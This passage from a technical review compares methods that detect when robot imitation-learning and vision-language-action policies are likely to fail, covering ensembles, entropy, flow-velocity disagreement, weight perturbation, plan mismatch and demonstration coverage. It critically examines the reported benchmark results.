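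The larger tests used simulated robot arms with cameras. In one, an arm pushed a T-shaped block into position. The first version had a single expert, a program rewarded for turning the block anticlockwise. In the second, half of the demonstrations came from another program that turned the block clockwise. Lee and colleagues let each policy run alone for 100 episodes and recorded whether each method would have asked for help.

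| Method | One expert: failures detected | One expert: successes without an alarm | Two experts: failures detected | Two experts: successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 83% | 92% | 100% | 52% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 100% | 11% | 29% | 90% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 2% | 58% | 66% |

The ensemble was barely better than guessing at detecting failures, with a balanced accuracy of about 56% with one expert and 60% with two. Adding the second expert mostly changed how often the ensemble asked for help. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 29%, but with one expert it had raised an alarm in nearly every episode, whether the policy failed or not, so the drop is not strong evidence against ensembles when several actions are right. Diff-DAgger's balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, which was still clearly higher than the ensemble's.

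The ensemble produced fewer false alarms with two experts, although the traffic island example suggests it would produce more. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the threshold is set from the training data. Suppose 15% of the recorded steps are close to an island and have variances around 80. Even a threshold at the 90% quantile would then be around 80, so a variance of 23.6 on the shoulder would never trigger a request. Harmless disagreement in the training data would thus raise the threshold enough for the ensemble to miss real failures.

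The researchers also changed the settings between the two versions. They lowered α from 99% to 90%, which makes requests more likely, and raised K from 1 to 2, which makes them less likely. The number of demonstrations rose from 40 to 50. The table therefore can't show how much of the change came from the second expert.

The results for another task, plugging in a charger, contain an error. Accuracy over all episodes must lie between the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. For EnsembleDAgger these shares are 22% and 27%, but the stated accuracy is 37%. For ThriftyDAgger they are 26% and 31%, but the stated accuracy is 21%. The paper's average gains in failure prediction include this task, so they are uncertain too.

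Diff-DAgger also led to better policies from the same number of demonstrations. With two pushing experts and camera images, the final policy succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 71% for behaviour cloning and 59% for EnsembleDAgger. On a real robot, it stacked cubes in 16 of 20 trials and loaded bread into a toaster in 19 of 20, while behaviour cloning managed 12 and 16. Those gaps could be due to chance, and the real-robot tests did not include an ensemble. Diff-DAgger trains only one network, so one update of the pushing policy took about half an hour, while EnsembleDAgger took 7.8 times as long. The failure-prediction tests used new starting positions but did not deliberately change the conditions.

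### Unfamiliar images and scattered actions

FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes its score without using the actions. Having two right ways round an island therefore doesn't raise the score. The method trains a flow model to convert the policy's internal encodings of familiar camera images into ordinary noise. An unfamiliar encoding ends up far from the centre of the noise distribution, and the squared distance is the score. This means the score also rises in unfamiliar places that the policy could handle. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this score performed best when Xu and colleagues compared it with others based on the smoothness and consistency of the actions.

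FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, adds up scores over a sliding window. It measures the novelty of the image encoding with random network distillation and the uncertainty of the actions with entropy.

Suppose the program draws many plans from one policy and sorts the steering angles into bins one degree wide. At the island, half of the angles fall in the bin at 10 degrees left and half in the one at 10 degrees right, giving a variance of 100 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. On the shoulder, the angles spread evenly over 20 neighbouring bins, giving a variance of 33 and an entropy of 3.0 nats. The policy is more uncertain on the shoulder, so ranking the two cases by entropy gives the correct order, while ranking them by variance reverses it. FIPER calculates this entropy for each future step of the plan and adds the results.

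FIPER raises an alarm only when its scores for unfamiliarity and entropy are both high. If the policy is confidently wrong, the entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm even in an unfamiliar place.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulations of sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object. In the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. Some test episodes had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a different starting shape. The researchers used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real-robot task for calibration. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 74% for its entropy score alone and 69% for FAIL-Detect's score. The comparison did not include an ensemble.

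FIPER's 78% balanced accuracy comes from a threshold without conformal prediction's guarantee. With that threshold, it detected 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A threshold with the guarantee gave the same balanced accuracy, detecting 72% of failures with false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Its alarms came later, after 47% of the maximum episode length on average instead of 30%. Its false alarm rate still exceeded the target of between 1% and 10%, probably because the test conditions differed from those in calibration. The researchers also chose each method's window length and type of threshold by its results on these same tasks, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would on a new task.

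### Learning from recorded failures

SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) detects failures in vision-language-action models. It trains a small network, or probe, on the model's activations just before the last layer, using runs labelled as successes or failures. At every step, the probe estimates the risk that the run will fail. Conformal prediction sets the risk threshold, which varies over time.

A probe trained on outcomes can learn that a choice between two good routes is harmless, but it needs recordings of failures, which may be dangerous to collect. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that the held-out tasks in the original tests of SAFE came from the same distribution as the training tasks. They therefore tested SAFE again under new conditions and compared it with SAFECAST, their version of SAFE whose data includes altered scenes and wording.

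The table compares the F1 scores of both methods with that of an alarm that sounds in every run. The F1 score combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Each figure is an average over nine calibration levels.

| Robot policy | Constant alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| π0, real robot | 73% | 41% | 54% |
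| π0-FAST, real robot | 77% | 75% | 81% |

SAFECAST beat SAFE with all four policies, but on the real robot running π0, a constant alarm beat both. A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and its score of 73% implies that about 58% of those runs failed. The detectors' scores are averages over nine calibration levels, and an engineer who chose one good level would do better. Even so, the result shows that beating another detector is little evidence that a detector is useful. This comparison did not include an ensemble either.

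### Two fine-tuned copies of a large model

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, build an ensemble from a single pretrained model by fine-tuning it twice on the same data in different random orders. They also change what the program compares, using a score called velocity-field disagreement.

1. The program draws a starting noise, and the first copy turns it into an action sequence in ten steps.
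2. At each step, both copies give a velocity for the same half-finished sequence.
3. The program squares the difference between the velocities and multiplies it by s/(1 − s), where s rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
4. It averages the results over the steps and over several starting noises, then repeats the procedure along the second copy's path.

Near the island, a half-finished plan may already lean left. If both copies have learned both routes, both will move this plan further left, so their velocities agree. They also agree when different starting noise leads the plan to the right. On the shoulder, training has not taught the copies a common direction, so their velocities may differ. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 when s is 0.5 and 9 when s is 0.9, so differences count most when the plan is nearly complete.

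The weight comes from a theorem about exact velocity fields that meet certain conditions. For these fields, the weighted difference, summed over the whole path, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two copies' action distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The average of this divergence over all pairs of copies is an approximate upper limit on the mutual information. The score therefore compares whole distributions, as the island case requires, without calculating the probability of any action.

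The researchers compared velocity disagreement with plain disagreement, the distance between separately generated actions, by measuring how well each score ranked ten long household tasks in a simulator by difficulty. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that success always fell as uncertainty rose. For SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, the correlation was 0.71 for velocity disagreement and 0.50 for plain disagreement. For two larger models, it was 0.53 and 0.44 for velocity disagreement, and 0.33 and −0.12 for plain disagreement. The negative value means that the two copies of that model tended to disagree more on the tasks where the model did better. An ensemble of two was useful for all three models when the program compared velocities.

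As a failure alarm, velocity disagreement had an average balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for FAIL-Detect's score. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, versus 58% for FAIL-Detect's score. The tests included changed layouts and camera angles in simulation, and unfamiliar background objects, such as fruit, around a real robot. Römer and colleagues did not test plain action disagreement as an alarm, so the results don't show how much comparing velocities improves the alarm, if at all.

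They also measured how much computation the alarm needs on the real robot. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the time the model takes by itself.

| Version | Flow steps compared | Starting noises | Balanced accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 2.48 |
| Two copies | 4 | 8 | 73% | 1.53 |
| Two copies | 1 | 8 | 72% | 1.29 |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 1.19 |
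| One copy and a randomly altered version of it | 1 | 1 | 68% | 1.17 |

Using four copies instead of two improved accuracy by five points, so an engineer with enough computing power may want more than two. The version that needs the least computing power, with no second round of training, was only two points less accurate than the simplest pair.

The program can use the same score to choose which demonstrations to request before the robot starts work. It picks tasks at random, favouring those with high uncertainty, and requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position. After 150 demonstrations on three real tasks, the policy's average success was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The copies can still inherit the same errors from their pretrained model, as the reward models did.

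### Random changes to one model's weights

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* develops the idea behind the version in the table that needs the least compute. The program makes four altered copies of one model by adding small random changes to some of its weights, and keeps them for the whole episode. The original and the four copies start from the same noise, and the score is the variance of their actions. Sharing the noise reduces the chance that the models differ only because they generated different routes, though a small change in the weights might still send one of them around the other side of the island.

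*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares this score, which uses altered weights, with the variance of five actions from one unaltered model that differ only in starting noise. That variance includes harmless differences in route. Over 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects, the average AUROC for separating failures from successes was 0.87 with altered weights, 0.84 with an entropy score like FIPER's, and 0.81 with different noise. Altering the weights gave a higher AUROC than changing the noise in all 12 groups of tests, but it was only 0.64 in the hardest group, where objects had moved.

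When a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup was given a black one, random network distillation did better, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.86, but the test had only 20 failures. The paper describes deep ensembles as too computationally demanding and does not run one.

As with MC-dropout, the engineer chooses how strong the random changes are. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. At 0.3, the real robot's AUROC in the tuning runs fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method needs no extra training, but it still relied on some failure data because the researchers tuned the strength on runs that included failures.

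Two more methods work with a single flow model. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates how uncertainty about the weights carries through the sampling steps to the final action. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures how much the path from noise to action curves. The path is almost straight when the next action is unambiguous and familiar. Measuring curvature takes almost no computation, but the path can also bend when several actions are right, so curvature alone may not distinguish those cases from unfamiliar situations.

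### Plans that do not fit together

A policy that replans before finishing its last plan provides another signal. If each plan covers 32 steps and the car carries out 8 of them, the remaining 24 overlap with the first 24 of the next plan. Seligmann and colleagues measure the mismatch between these overlapping steps and divide it by how far the car is planned to move, since the same error matters more in a slow, precise movement.

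A car approaching the island can safely switch once from left to right, so the score is a running average in which each new mismatch counts for 10%. A mismatch that lasts one step adds 10% of its size to the score, and one that lasts ten steps adds 65%. The score therefore rises when a policy keeps changing its plan, which is a problem even if every plan would have worked.

The second half of VLA-FAIL measures how far the model's last-layer activations are from those on its fine-tuning data, allowing for how much each activation normally varies. This measurement always uses the same starting noise, so a random choice of route doesn't affect the score. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high. Computing both adds about 1% to 2% to the running time.

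The researchers tested VLA-FAIL with two vision-language-action models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per model and task, and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulator benchmark with altered scenes. They compared it with other scores, including Diff-DAgger's loss, but the main comparison had no ensemble. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that were correct and the share of failures detected over all thresholds. Averaged over the 12 combinations of real task and model, this area was 0.86 for VLA-FAIL and 0.82 for Diff-DAgger's loss. VLA-FAIL's mismatch score alone averaged 0.89, so adding its second score reduced the average.

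Adding it is meant to give earlier warning. Seligmann and colleagues also calculated a measure that combines precision with detection time, where lower is better. On LIBERO-Plus, the combination lowered this measure from 0.27 to 0.18 for one model but made no real difference for the other (0.46 and 0.47). VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the activations and the plans stay consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction. These failures resemble cases in which all members of an ensemble agree but are wrong.

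### Distance from the demonstrations

Ensemble disagreement is an indirect sign that the demonstrations don't cover a situation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure coverage directly, using the internal encodings of one trained model. Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process, the same Bayesian model that EnsembleDAgger's ensemble was meant to approximate. With only one stored demonstration, at distance d from the current situation, the score is

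1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ),

where ℓ sets the scale of distances and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. The calculation doesn't use the expert's actions, so two right answers can't raise it. When a new demonstration arrives, the score for that situation drops as soon as the program updates the calculation, without waiting for the policy to be any better there.

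This study includes the most direct comparison with ensembles. Keller and colleagues repeated the household-task experiment with SmolVLA, using two trained policies for the ensemble scores. They tested whether each score ranked the tasks by success, and whether they could use it to choose which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. For the second test, 0 is the result of a random choice and 1 is the result of the best possible choice in hindsight. The last column gives the processor time needed to score 500 situations.

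| Score | Rank correlation with success | Gain from handing over | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, from the image and text encoding | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Coverage, from the action encoding | 0.75 | 0.51 | 8.9 |
| Velocity disagreement, two policies | 0.75 | 0.48 | 38.8 |
| Plain action disagreement, two policies | 0.56 | 0.35 | not given |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 0.43 | 0.29 | not given |
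| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.82 | 0.52 | not given |

The coverage scores matched the better ensemble score with a fraction of the computation. But counting the demonstrations for each task (last row) did at least as well, which limits what any of these results can prove. At the start of the experiment, three of the ten tasks were in the training data and seven were not, so a score mainly had to separate these two groups. The count would not help with a task or scene that nobody had labelled.

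Every score did poorly when the program had to choose between starting situations within the same task, and the best gain was 0.11. About 44% of the variation in outcomes within a task was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score calculated before the robot moves can predict.

The choice within a task became easier when the researchers reworded instructions, dimmed the lights or blacked out a camera, and trained the stronger policy to cope with such changes. The gain rose to 0.46 for coverage in the action encoding and 0.40 for velocity disagreement. The difference was small but larger than the statistical error. However, some unfamiliar inputs were harmless. Mild image noise, for example, raised the score of the robot's wrist camera without reducing success. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the original.

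Separate coverage scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's position can also show which input is unfamiliar. When the wrist camera went black, its score separated the altered images from normal ones perfectly, while the scores for the other inputs stayed at chance. A person asked for help would then know to check that camera first. An instruction that names objects missing from the scene is harder to detect, because the instruction and the scene are each familiar. None of the separate scores detected it, but coverage in the action encoding and velocity disagreement both did.

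All of these experiments used one small model in simulation. In the handover tests, control always passed to another policy before the robot had moved, so the tests don't show whether a warning partway through a task would give a person enough time to take over.
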